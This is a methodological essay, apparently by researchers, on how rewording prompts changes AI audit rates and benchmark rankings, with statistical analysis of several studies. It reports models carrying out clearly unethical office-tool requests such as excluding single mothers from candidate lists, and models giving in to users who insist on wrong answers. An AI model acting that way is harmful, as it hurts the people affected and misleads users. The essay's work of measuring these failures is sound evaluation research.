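Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, gave 30 models a set of ordinary office tools and asked them to do things that were clearly wrong, such as excluding single mothers from a list of job candidates. They used two system prompts, one neutral and one that also told the model to refuse unethical requests. Overall, the models carried out the harmful request in 13.64% of trials with the neutral prompt and 2.76% with the ethical one. The ethical prompt adds an instruction rather than rewording the neutral one, but the result shows what a shift nearly common to all the models looks like in real data.

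The researchers also added a sentence of social pressure to some requests. The six versions rank in the same order under both system prompts. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

| Pressure in the request | Ethical prompt | Neutral prompt | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims prior approval | 3.79% | 15.10% | 1.51 |
| Calls it a small extension of earlier work | 3.14% | 15.02% | 1.70 |
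| Says a superior wants it | 3.04% | 14.76% | 1.71 |
| Sets a tight deadline | 2.49% | 14.03% | 1.85 |
| None | 2.35% | 12.27% | 1.76 |
| Says everyone does it | 1.74% | 10.68% | 1.91 |

As in the invented example, the gap between the top and bottom versions grows, here from 2.05 to 4.42 points, while the ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.4. The shifts are similar but tend to be smaller where the rate was already higher. The first two versions are 0.08 points apart under the neutral prompt, a difference of about 13 responses out of 16,200 per version, so chance probably contributed a little to the perfect match.

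Averaging rates over many models understates a shift common to all of them. Between templates A and B, the average rate rises from 15.4% to 37.7%, an increase of 1.2 in log-odds, although each model's log-odds rose by 1.5. In *Lumen-bench*, the pooled rates imply that the neutral prompt multiplies the odds of a harmful action by 5.6. But when Bonás and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that gives each model its own baseline, the estimate was 11.5, with a 95% interval from 6.5 to 20.1. Some of the difference may come from the regression's adjustments for language, pressure and type of request. The regression also estimates a single prompt effect for all models, so it can't show whether the two prompts rank them differently.

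Two logically equivalent descriptions of a choice can produce very different responses. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of 1,640 responses to one description and 68.8% of 1,640 responses to the other, an increase in the pooled odds by a factor of about 49. If every model had shifted by the same amount, ranking the models by how often they chose B would give the same order under both descriptions. But the pooled figures would also fit a case where some models shifted a lot and others hardly at all.

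Rewording the judge's prompt, rather than the prompts given to the models, can also shift scores without changing the ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that such rewording substantially changed absolute scores, but the models' ranking on MTBench, a dialogue benchmark, stayed the same.

### When two models change places

Suppose one model has a higher rate than another under template A, and the gap between them in log-odds is g. A new template adds its common shift to both models, so the gap changes only by the difference between their specific shifts. The models therefore keep their order unless the specific shift of the initially lower-rate model exceeds that of the higher-rate model by g or more.

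Models 3 and 4 in the first table, at 10% and 20%, are 0.81 apart in log-odds. Suppose a new template has a specific shift of +0.5 for model 3 and −0.5 for model 4. These shifts differ by 1.0, which is more than 0.81, so the models change places. With a common shift of 1.5, model 3 scores 45.1% and model 4 scores 40.5%. With a common shift of −1.5, they score 3.9% and 3.3%. The order reverses in both cases, although an auditor would need far more responses to detect the reversal in the second.

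An auditor doesn't know the specific shifts for a wording she hasn't tried, but she can estimate how widely they vary. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the difference between two of them has standard deviation s√2. The pair then reverses with probability Φ(−g/(s√2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Standard deviation of specific shifts (s) | Gap of 0.5 (such as 10% and 15.5%) | Gap of 1 (10% and 23%) | Gap of 2 (10% and 45%) |
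|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 24% | 8% |

Only the ratio of g to s matters, so the same values recur along the diagonals. The five models in the invented example are well separated, with neighbours 0.75 to 0.98 apart. With s at 0.5, a new template would reverse about half a pair out of their ten on average. The same rewordings would reverse many more pairs among closely matched models.

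The chance of at least one reversal also grows with the number of templates. A pair with a 24% chance of reversing under one rewording has a 75% chance of reversing under at least one of five independent rewordings. But the formula probably overstates the risk for closely related models. Two versions of one company's assistant may well respond to a rewording in similar ways, and if their specific shifts have a correlation of 0.5, the 24% chance falls to 16%.

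Changing a test from one conversational turn to two produced a clear reversal. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models that reason about images give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. In the single-turn version, the user asserts the wrong answer along with the question. In the multi-turn version, the model answers first and the user then objects. Each rate is the share of responses in which the model's reasoning gave in, averaged over five kinds of pressure.

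| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-4 | 61.4% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 44.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5% | 52.1% |
| Grok-4.2 | 37.1% | 10.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| Average | 40.8% | 37.5% |

Grok's rate falls by 26 points and it changes places with Gemini, but an auditor who looked only at the average would see a fall of just 3.3 points. We can check the condition for reversal using the coefficients from Islam and colleagues' logistic model, which gives each AI model its own turn effect. Grok starts 1.63 above Gemini in log-odds, and the move to two turns lowers it by 3.58 relative to Gemini, which is enough to reverse their order. These log-odds are for a given question, so they are larger than the values implied by the averages in the table. Some of Grok's multi-turn responses were missing, but that alone is unlikely to explain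 such a large change.

GPT and Claude also swap places, but they started only half a point apart, so a much smaller difference in their specific shifts was enough to reverse them. Together, the two swaps lower ρ to 0.80.

The same condition applies when an auditor ranks something other than models. Islam and colleagues wrote three more paraphrases of each kind of pressure, such as "It's" followed by the wrong answer in place of "The answer is". On the log-odds scale, the spread between kinds of pressure was 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. A flat assertion remained the most effective, and an appeal to authority came second. Among the other three, social pressure was reliably stronger than a stated belief, but the gaps were too small to rank a user's expression of strong conviction relative to either.

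To estimate s, an auditor needs several models and several templates. If she tests only one model, she can't tell whether a change in its rate is common to all models or specific to that one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides the variation in results among items, prompt variants, repeated runs and the interactions between them. In its analysis, holding the model fixed removes the model's average effect but not the model's interactions with the sampled items and prompts.

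Averaging over more prompts reduces such an interaction, but repeating one prompt many times does not. If the auditor averages each model's log-odds over four new templates with independent specific shifts, s halves and the chance of reversal falls from 24% to 8%. The variants have to measure the same thing, so *Hidden Measurement Error* requires them to share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method.

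### Floors and ceilings

A common shift can't reorder the true rates, but it can make a ranking based on a limited number of responses unreliable. Suppose a template lowers the log-odds for each of the five invented models by 4. Their true rates are then 0.04%, 0.10%, 0.20%, 0.46% and 1.21%, in the same order as before. If the auditor takes 100 responses from each model, there is a 45% chance that the four lowest models all score zero, and a 13% chance that all five do. This is a floor effect, in which the models still differ but the behaviour is too rare under the template for the audit to detect the differences.

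A ranking becomes less informative well before the rates reach zero. Suppose two models are 0.5 apart in log-odds, and each gives 200 independent responses. Under a template that puts their rates at 50% and 62%, they will appear in the wrong order in fewer than 1% of tests. Under a template that puts them at 2.0% and 3.3%, they will appear in the wrong order in 17% of tests and tie in another 9%. An auditor could easily mistake such a reversal or tie for a model-specific effect of the wording, even though the template lowered both models' log-odds equally.

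Many models never take a harmful action under the ethical prompt in *Lumen-bench*, which creates a floor effect. Bonás and colleagues compared each model's rate of harmful actions in Spanish with its rate in English. With the ethical prompt, 10 models had a higher rate in Spanish, 8 had a lower one and 12 tied, mostly at zero. With the neutral prompt, 22 had a higher rate in Spanish, 4 had a lower one and 4 tied. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference under the neutral prompt is statistically significant.

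The floor doesn't explain every such discrepancy, because Portuguese shows the opposite pattern. Its rates were significantly higher than the English rates under the ethical prompt but not under the neutral prompt, even though fewer models tied under the neutral prompt. Changing the prompt may also have changed the effect of language.

Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, took no harmful action in any of their 6,480 trials under the two prompts. GPT-5-mini took a harmful action in three trials, so its lower place in the ranking rests on those three responses. A rate of zero has no finite log-odds, so the researchers had to drop the first three models from their regression.

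Models tied at the lowest rate of harmful actions may still behave very differently in other ways. Bonás and colleagues gave each model 110 legitimate tasks that used the same tools. Gemini completed all of them, while Claude Haiku completed 61. A low rate of harmful actions is therefore better evidence of good judgment for Gemini than for Claude Haiku, which might have avoided some harmful actions only because it failed to use the tools.

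Gaps between rates also shrink near 100%. Raising the log-odds of the five invented models by 4 puts the lowest two at 52.7% and 74.2% and the highest two at 93.2% and 97.3%. The gap between the lowest two grows from 3 points under template A to 21, while the gap between the highest two shrinks from 20 points to 4. A template that strongly provokes the behaviour is therefore useful for comparing models that rarely show it, but less useful for comparing models that show it often.

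### Rankings that move when scores barely do

The opposite problem arises when models have such similar scores that a small change reorders them. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for choosing models for German public administration, tested 15 of its 39 models with three prompts for summarizing EU legal documents. The prompts ranged from a generic instruction to a detailed request for four named sections, so they differed in more than wording. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models moved by up to seven places on the overall score and up to ten on one of its component measures.

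Whether the order will hold depends on how the changes compare with the gaps between neighbouring models, not with the full spread. The 15 models span 0.242, so the average gap between neighbours is 0.017, half the median model's change. Models in the middle of the ranking were closer still, and Dalerci and colleagues note that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a model several places. The top and bottom groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

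Results for the separate measures fit this explanation. BERTScore and SemScore compare a summary's content with that of a reference summary, and a judge model scores factual correctness.

| Measure | Change in average score, generic to detailed prompt | Spread between best and worst model | Mean τ between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.028 | 0.121 | 0.505 |
| SemScore | 0.008 | 0.188 | 0.644 |
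| Factual correctness | 0.027 | 0.470 | 0.695 |
| Overall score | 0.021 | 0.242 | 0.683 |

The average shift is almost the same for BERTScore and factual correctness, but the models are spread nearly four times as widely on factual correctness, and their order is more stable. Two prompts put about a quarter of the pairs of models in opposite orders on BERTScore (τ = 0.505), compared with about 15% on factual correctness (τ = 0.695). The condition for reversal would predict a difference in this direction, but three measures are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways. Factual correctness alone has a slightly higher τ than the overall score, so Dalerci and colleagues are not quite right that combining the measures gives a more stable ranking than any single one.

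They also left out a fourth measure, the proportion of the summary written in German, because most models were nearly tied at the maximum.

Dalerci and colleagues interpret the higher scores under detailed prompts as a general upward shift, not as an effect that differs between models. That may describe the averages fairly, but a general shift can't change the order, so the changes in rank must come from model-specific effects, noise or both. Noise probably explains some of them. In a separate analysis of all 39 models on the public summarization datasets, which include these legal documents, only 26% of neighbouring pairs had distinguishable scores, even with the prompt unchanged.

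## Does sensitivity to wording lie in the models or in the scoring?

When a score changes with the template, the model may have given a different answer, or the scorer may have treated the same answer differently. Suppose a model replies "B" to one template and "The second option is right" to another. A program that looks for the letter B will accept the first reply and reject the second, although both pick the same option. If some models vary the form of their replies more than others, this error will also reorder them. Researchers have studied the problem mostly on capability benchmarks, where the correct answer is known, which makes it easier to tell a change in the model's answer from a scoring error.

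### Thousands of reworded instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how much model rankings depend on the wording of an instruction. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks, checked the rewrites by hand and kept roughly 200 per task. They then ran between 11 and 16 open models on 100 examples under each rewrite. The rankings agreed least on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, where Kendall's W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54. With this many rewrites, W nearly equals the mean pairwise ρ.

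On one task, the model T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, the model rankings from at least one pair of paraphrases had a negative τ. But a task with 200 paraphrases has 19,900 pairs, so chance would produce some extreme cases.

Which models came out on top also depended on how the researchers combined scores across paraphrases. A developer who will use one fixed prompt may care about each model's best score, while someone who can't control the wording may care about its average. On most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction were not the top three by either measure. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest best score, 0.74, but averaged 0.17 and 0.15. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between best and average. Falcon's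 would be 0.74 × 0.43 = 0.32.

They scored the language puzzles with the benchmark's official script and most other tasks by exact string matching, which they call "somewhat strict" but fair. Some of their examples look like scoring failures. In a smaller test of OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 was asked which of two words rhymes with another, and it scored 6% when a comma came before the options and 73% when a dash did. Picking one of the two words at random would give about 50%, so being bad at rhymes can't alone explain the 6%. Either the model often replied with something other than the two words, or the script failed to recognize its choice.

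Agreement was higher on the 15 harder tasks (W between 0.63 and 0.87), where every template included an example of the expected answer format. Formatting may therefore have caused much of the disagreement on the puzzles, but the tasks and the set of models also differed.

Formatting seems a less likely explanation for other results. Flan-T5-XL scored 19% on "Write a word that excludes the letter" and 81% when "lacks" replaced "excludes". The scoring script only has to check a word for a letter, so the model may well have misunderstood "excludes". Across all paraphrase pairs with this edit, Flan-T5-XL gained 46 points on average, while the smaller Flan-T5-Large lost 28.

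### Changing the scorer

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three proprietary ones on six benchmarks, using 12 templates per benchmark. On five of the six, they compared a conventional scorer with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's response and decided whether the two answers matched.

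The conventional scorer differed by benchmark. On the three multiple-choice sets, it compared log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each option is as the model's next words, without using the written answer. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, it counted the words a response shared with the reference answer. On MATH, it extracted the final expression and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, had no conventional scorer.

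| Benchmark | Conventional scoring, mean ρ | Judge, same models, mean ρ | Judge, all seven models, mean ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The first three rows compare the scorers on the four open models. NarrativeQA also has four models, one open and three proprietary. The paper's text gives NarrativeQA's conventional ρ as 0.40, but its results table gives 0.59.

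ARC-Challenge is the clearest case. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% (chance level with four options) to 90%, depending on the template. Under the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. (The text also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 templates, though 0.017 would fit.) Gemma-2 therefore wrote the right answer about 90% of the time under every template, and the low scores came from the log-likelihood scoring.

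The templates suggest how this happened. One sets the reply format as "I have chosen option [choice]", so the natural first word is "I", and the probability of each option at that point is a poor guide to the one the model will choose. Others number the options instead of lettering them. Two earlier papers had found the same weakness. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the probabilities of the first token (a word or part of one) often misrepresent what instruction-tuned models write, and are more sensitive to prompt format than the written answers are. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that when the two disagree, the written answer is more robust to changes in the question.

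Word matching fails in a simpler way. If the reference answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", the response gets half marks despite being correct. A template that encourages models to spell out numbers would lower their scores without changing their answers. The MATH scorer recognizes equivalent expressions, and on MATH the judge made almost no difference to ρ.

Hua and colleagues also checked that their result did not depend on one judge or on recent models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, mean ρ on ARC-Challenge was 0.96 instead of 0.95. Both judges were among the models under test, but a judge that only compares a response with a known answer has little opportunity to favour its own responses. For the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8. Hua and colleagues did not rescore the tasks that Mizrahi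 and colleagues used, so it is unknown how much of that earlier instability came from string matching.

### What remains under the judge

The improvement on ARC-Challenge is real, since the rank correlation for the same four models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. We would see a correlation of about 0.92 if the two closest models, Llama-3.1 at 82.6% and Ministral at 83.5%, swapped places under three of the 12 templates and the rankings were otherwise identical.

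On the other two multiple-choice sets, much of the apparent stability comes from the three proprietary models. Mean ρ on GPQA Diamond is 0.50 for the four open models and 0.90 for all seven, because a wider range of ability raises ρ. If the proprietary models always took the top three places in the same order, a mean ρ of 0.50 among the other four would give 0.91 for all seven. Even if the four open models were ranked in random order under every template, the mean for all seven would be 0.82. The table therefore supports the claim that the judge makes rankings more stable, but not the claim that models of similar ability keep their order on hard questions, where their scores are probably close.

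The human check helps to separate the judge's accuracy from the models' stability. For each benchmark, three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates, making 10,800 judgments in total. Hua and colleagues compared the students' majority verdict with the judge's using Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. κ was about 0.98 or higher on four benchmarks, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA, where the students also agreed less with one another. The judge was a good substitute for people on most of these tasks.

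But the students' marks also show that templates changed many answers. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 for only 52% of the questions. The figure was 86% on ARC-Challenge and 73% across all six benchmarks. Hua and colleagues take these results as evidence that templates have "minimal impact" on correctness. That is hard to accept for GPQA, where the marks changed at least once on nearly half the questions. Random sampling can't explain the changes, since the models always chose the most probable next token. But the templates changed the option labels and the answer format as well as the phrasing, so the changes are not all effects of wording.

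An average score can hide changes in individual answers when they cancel out. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely changed between templates, yet its answers to 14% of the sampled questions switched between right and wrong.

### Rewording the question itself

Rigid scoring is a less obvious explanation when the answer format stays the same and only the question changes, as in the synonym and syntax tests that Kostić and colleagues ran on 23 models. Besides MMLU, they used SQuAD, which asks models to find an answer in a Wikipedia passage, and AMEGA, which asks for written answers about clinical cases. A language model scores the AMEGA answers against medical guidelines, with up to 50 points per case.

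The synonym version left the answer in each SQuAD passage unchanged. For the syntactic version, a parser identified which of eight transformations each sentence's grammar allowed, and a model then applied one of them to the main clause.

| Benchmark | Questions | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, syntax | τ, synonyms | τ, syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 15,858 | 7.72 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
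| SQuAD (word overlap) | 1,000 | 3.38 | 2.72 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (points out of 50) | 135 | 1.25 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Scores fell most on MMLU, but its ranking was the most stable. On SQuAD, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th when words were replaced with synonyms, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 14th to 9th when the syntax was changed. Kostić and colleagues call the rankings brittle on complex tasks, but complexity may not be the cause. Each question has its own rewrite, so chance gains and losses average out better over MMLU's 15,858 questions than over AMEGA's 135. The AMEGA scores are also close together, with 15 of the 23 models between 34 and 40 points, so small changes can reorder them. Even at a τ of 0.87, only about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed order.

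AMEGA already uses a language model for scoring, so switching to a language-model judge doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. On SQuAD, Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers in three ways, and the size of the loss depended on the scoring. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered scores by 4.2 points under exact matching, 3.4 under word overlap and 1.8 under a measure of similar meaning. New syntax lowered them by 2.7, 2.7 and 1.7 points. Compared with exact matching, the more lenient similarity measure more than halves the loss from synonyms and almost removes the difference between synonyms and syntax. Some loss remains, but a point on the similarity measure is not equivalent to a point under exact matching, because the similarity measure gives partial credit for answers that are nearly right.

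Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, also found that rewording lowered scores but left rankings fairly stable. They tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They took the most probable next token as the answer, a method open to Hua and colleagues' objection. But they used the same answer format for the original and reworded questions, so the format alone is unlikely to have caused the drop in scores.

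The scoring may still have failed for some models. Six of the 34 averaged 24%, with almost identical scores on every benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option number. One of the six was gemma-7b-it, but a later version of the same model, gemma-1.1-7b-it, averaged 59%.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, argue that sensitivity to wording comes from how models process prompts. A language model turns a prompt into vectors of numbers, called hidden states, which change from layer to layer and determine the probability of the next token. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let g be the gradient, which measures how strongly the log-probability of the correct answer responds to small changes in h₀. When h₀ and h₁ are close together, the log-probabilities for the two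 prompts differ by at most about ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones, whereas an image classifier moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart, which makes it hard to keep their outputs equal. When they forced the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer, sensitivity to wording consistently fell.

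This is evidence that differences in wording persist inside the model, but it is weaker evidence that they change the written answer. A high upper limit shows only that a large difference is possible. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to a length of 1, so they can never be more than 2 apart. Liu and Chu also measured the probability of a single token, in models of at most 4 billion parameters. That measure is close to the one that misrepresented Gemma-2's answers.

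### Do more capable models depend less on wording?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, suggest that sensitivity largely disappears once a model masters a task. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 configurations that combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise and two sampling temperatures. They counted a model as robust on a question only if all 24 outputs were the same. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness across models and datasets.

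Part of this relationship between accuracy and consistency is a ceiling effect, because a model that is almost always right can rarely switch between right and wrong answers. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore compared their results with a baseline in which every question has the same chance of a correct answer. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, models were 95% to 97% accurate and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of reviews. The baseline predicted consistent answers on only 33% to 54% of reviews.

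Beating this baseline is easy because real questions differ in difficulty. A model with a 90% chance of being right on every question would be right under all 24 configurations only 8% of the time. A model that is always right on 80% of the questions and has a 50% chance on the rest is also 90% accurate, but it gives consistent answers on 80% of the questions. If the configurations are independent, having the same chance of being right on every question produces the lowest consistency possible for a given accuracy. The result therefore shows that errors concentrate on particular questions. This is more than a ceiling effect, but it does not show that learning a task makes a model robust to wording.

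The 92.4% also comes from pooling six datasets whose average accuracy ranges from 45% to 97%, so it probably reflects differences between easy and hard datasets more than differences between models. An auditor compares models on the same items, where models with similar accuracy can still differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were both about 94% accurate, but their answers were consistent on 78% and 56% of the questions, respectively. Part of this gap might come from formatting, because the comparison counts two replies as different if one contains an extra word.

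Kostić and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on MMLU, where larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms (a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of model size). This is probably because the weakest models scored barely above chance to begin with. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7%, about the level of guessing, and lost 0.9 points, while GPT-OSS-120B started at 86.1% and lost 9.7. A model that guesses can change its answer on most questions without lowering its score, so it can look robust if we measure accuracy but unstable if we count changed answers.

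### When there is no correct answer

Scoring errors can similarly affect a behavioural audit. If an auditor detected refusals by searching for "I can't help with that", a template that led models to refuse in different words would appear to make them more compliant. A judge model would avoid this mistake. But an audit usually has no reference answers, so the score depends on the judge's own threshold for, for example, how much praise counts as flattery. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges are also sensitive to the wording of their own prompts.

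*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which counts errors in models' moral reasoning, tests the two sources of sensitivity separately. It changes the prompt that elicits the reasoning to check whether the errors become more or less common, and changes the judge's prompt to check whether the labels are reliable.

Wording may also have a larger real effect when a question has no correct answer. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, made the same kinds of changes to factual questions and to survey questions about politics and values. They tested four families of models with random sampling turned off, and counted "1" and "A" as the same answer when both referred to the same option. For each question, they calculated the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer.

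When they paraphrased the instruction, this share averaged 0.938 for factual questions and 0.888 for survey questions. The two types barely differed when words were replaced with near synonyms (0.938 and 0.933), and differed most when the options were reordered (0.485 and 0.328). Kamal and colleagues suggest that a correct answer constrains a model, while the wording of an opinion question can cue the response. The datasets also differ in other ways, including their response scales, and every question forced a choice between options, so the gap may not be the same size for the free-form replies in most audits.

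A model has made a mistake if a faithful rewording changes its answer on a benchmark from right to wrong. In an audit, a model that praises a weak poem under one template and criticizes it under another may have behaved differently in a way that matters to users, and a more accurate judge would confirm the difference. Stable rates don't prove that the scoring is good, since a judge that gave every response the same score would also produce them. To find out whether a difference comes from the models or the scoring, the auditor can have people score a sample of responses from each template without knowing which template was used. If the rates based on these scores also differ more between templates than between repeated runs of one template, the prompts changed what the models did.

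## What happens to behaviour rates and rankings when the elicitation prompt is reworded?

The elicitation prompt is the one an audit gives to the models under test, not the one it gives to the judge. Researchers have reworded elicitation prompts in audits of sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to them), refusal and moral choice. Most report either how far the rates moved or whether one finding still held. AlienBench is unusual because its scores and rank correlations are both available for every pair of wordings.

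### Average rates that barely moved

Li and colleagues tested whether models prioritise a person or animal at low risk over an object about to be damaged. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite all 285 of their prompts, with instructions to keep every physical fact and number and to leave the two possible actions in their original order. The 262 rewrites that passed a check on meaning cover all 34 of the benchmark's families. A family is one basic scene, such as a dog and a camera in shallow water, with variants that change only the person or animal. Four of the nine models answered each rewrite four times, and the researchers compared these answers with the models' existing answers to the 262 original prompts.

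| Model | Person or animal first, original | Paraphrased | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.69% | 11.74% | −2.96 | −6.30 to +0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.37% | 19.47% | +2.10 | −4.82 to +9.06 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.70% | 15.65% | −1.05 | −5.64 to +3.78 |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.63% | 73.00% | −5.63 | −22.27 to +9.78 |

None of the changes is statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is robust to these rewrites, but add that the test doesn't establish that arbitrary rewording has no effect. Even the conclusion about these rewrites needs care, because the intervals are wide. DeepSeek's includes a fall of 6.3 points, more than two fifths of its original rate, and GLM's includes a rise of more than half its original rate. None of the four intervals is narrow enough to show that a rate was stable to within 5 points.

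Jev's interval is wide because the researchers resampled whole families when they calculated it. With 34 families, a width of 32 points implies that Jev's rate typically changed by roughly 40 to 50 points within a family, up in some and down in others. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the average fell by less than 6 points. DeepSeek's interval implies changes of only 8 to 10 points within a family, which is about what chance would produce with about 30 responses per family under each wording. Jev chooses between options instead of writing text, so it may not be typical.

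Li and colleagues don't report a rank correlation. The four models in the table keep their order, so ρ is 1, but this is weak evidence that rankings survive rewording. Jev starts 60 points above the others, and those three would keep their order by chance one time in six. Li and colleagues also didn't retest the pairs most likely to swap, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and dots3-note-prev, which had rates of 31.05% and 32.02% under the original prompts.

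Another weakness of the comparison is that GPT-5.6 Terra labelled the answers to the paraphrased prompts, while other models labelled the answers to the originals. This probably made little difference. The two original judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses from models accessed through an API, so it's usually obvious which action a response puts first.

Changing how long the models think had a larger effect than rewording. When Li and colleagues raised thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest, Kimi's rate fell from 16.93% to 5.26% and GLM's from 17.54% to 5.96%. DeepSeek's rate fell less, from 14.12% to 7.19%, and went from the lowest of the three to the highest.

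### Rewording as a control

Auditors can also use paraphrases to measure how much of another effect comes from the act of editing the text. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues took 96 conversations in which a model had already correctly judged that the object was at greater risk. They edited those judgments in two ways, either removing the statement of which side was at greater risk or only paraphrasing it.

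The model dots3-note-prev chose the object in 97.14% of continuations with its original judgments, 81.51% without the stated risk and 91.41% with the paraphrase. Removing the risk judgment seems to lower the rate by 15.63 points, but the paraphrase alone lowered it by 5.73. Li and colleagues also report the 9.90-point difference between the two edited versions, which is a fairer estimate of the judgment's effect. An audit that compares a neutral prompt with a threatening one could use the same control by adding a second neutral prompt in different words.

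### When scores and order change independently

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen compared all six wordings of AlienBench with one another. Across the 15 pairs, ρ ranged from 0.58 to 0.97 with a median of 0.75. The average change in a model's score ranged from 0.49 to 2.38 points on the ten-point scale, with a median of 1.21. In six pairs, the average change was within the researchers' limit of 1 point, but only one pair reached their minimum ρ of 0.9.

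Those six pairs are formed from the original wording and rewordings B, D and E, which all ask for a "creature". Rewording A asks for an "organism" and C for a "living being". The averages below are calculated from the published scores and correlations.

| Pairs of wordings | Number of pairs | Average change in a model's score | Mean ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "creature" | 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| At least one says "organism" or "living being" | 9 | 1.67 | 0.76 |

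Scores change more than twice as much in the pairs that include a broader noun as in the other pairs, but the rankings agree just as well. The broader noun may not be what raised the scores under A and C, because they are also the only wordings that say "a planet other than Earth".

Rewording A raised scores by 2.38 points on average and rewording E by only 0.24, but A's ranking was closer to the original (ρ = 0.88, against 0.66 for E). If we subtract these average increases, the remaining changes for individual models have the same average size under both rewordings, 0.65 points. A kept the ranking closer to the original mainly because it also spread the models further apart. The standard deviation of the ten models' scores was 1.69 under A and 1.24 under E, so model-specific changes of the same size reordered more models under E. E left the top three and the bottom model in place and reordered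 the six in between.

### How much of the disagreement is noise?

A minimum ρ of 0.9 was probably too strict for a test with ten responses per model and rewording. The published scores and standard deviations for the original wording imply a repeat reliability of about 0.94 with 30 responses per model. If a model's responses vary as much under the rewordings as under the original, reliability with ten responses would be between 0.80 and 0.91, depending on how far apart the models score under each rewording. Even if wording had no effect on the order, the expected correlation between two wordings would then be between 0.84 and 0.92, so most pairs would have fallen short of 0.9.

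The expected correlation averages about 0.88 over the 15 pairs, and the observed ρ averages 0.76. Noise therefore explains roughly half of the gap between the observed ρ and perfect agreement. The rest is probably an effect of wording, although an estimate from ten models is imprecise. Collecting thirty responses for each rewording would have required 1,000 more responses and made 0.9 a reasonable standard.

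GPT-6 Astra shows the clearest sign of a real model-specific effect. It averaged 5.07 under C and 2.13 under D, a fall of 2.94, compared with 0.95 for the average model. It tied for sixth place under C and came last under D. Astra's responses vary less than most models' responses, and the standard error of its fall is only about 0.47. We should discount this result a little because it is the most striking case among ten models and 15 pairs, but Astra's fall still exceeds the average by 2 points, which is more than four standard errors.

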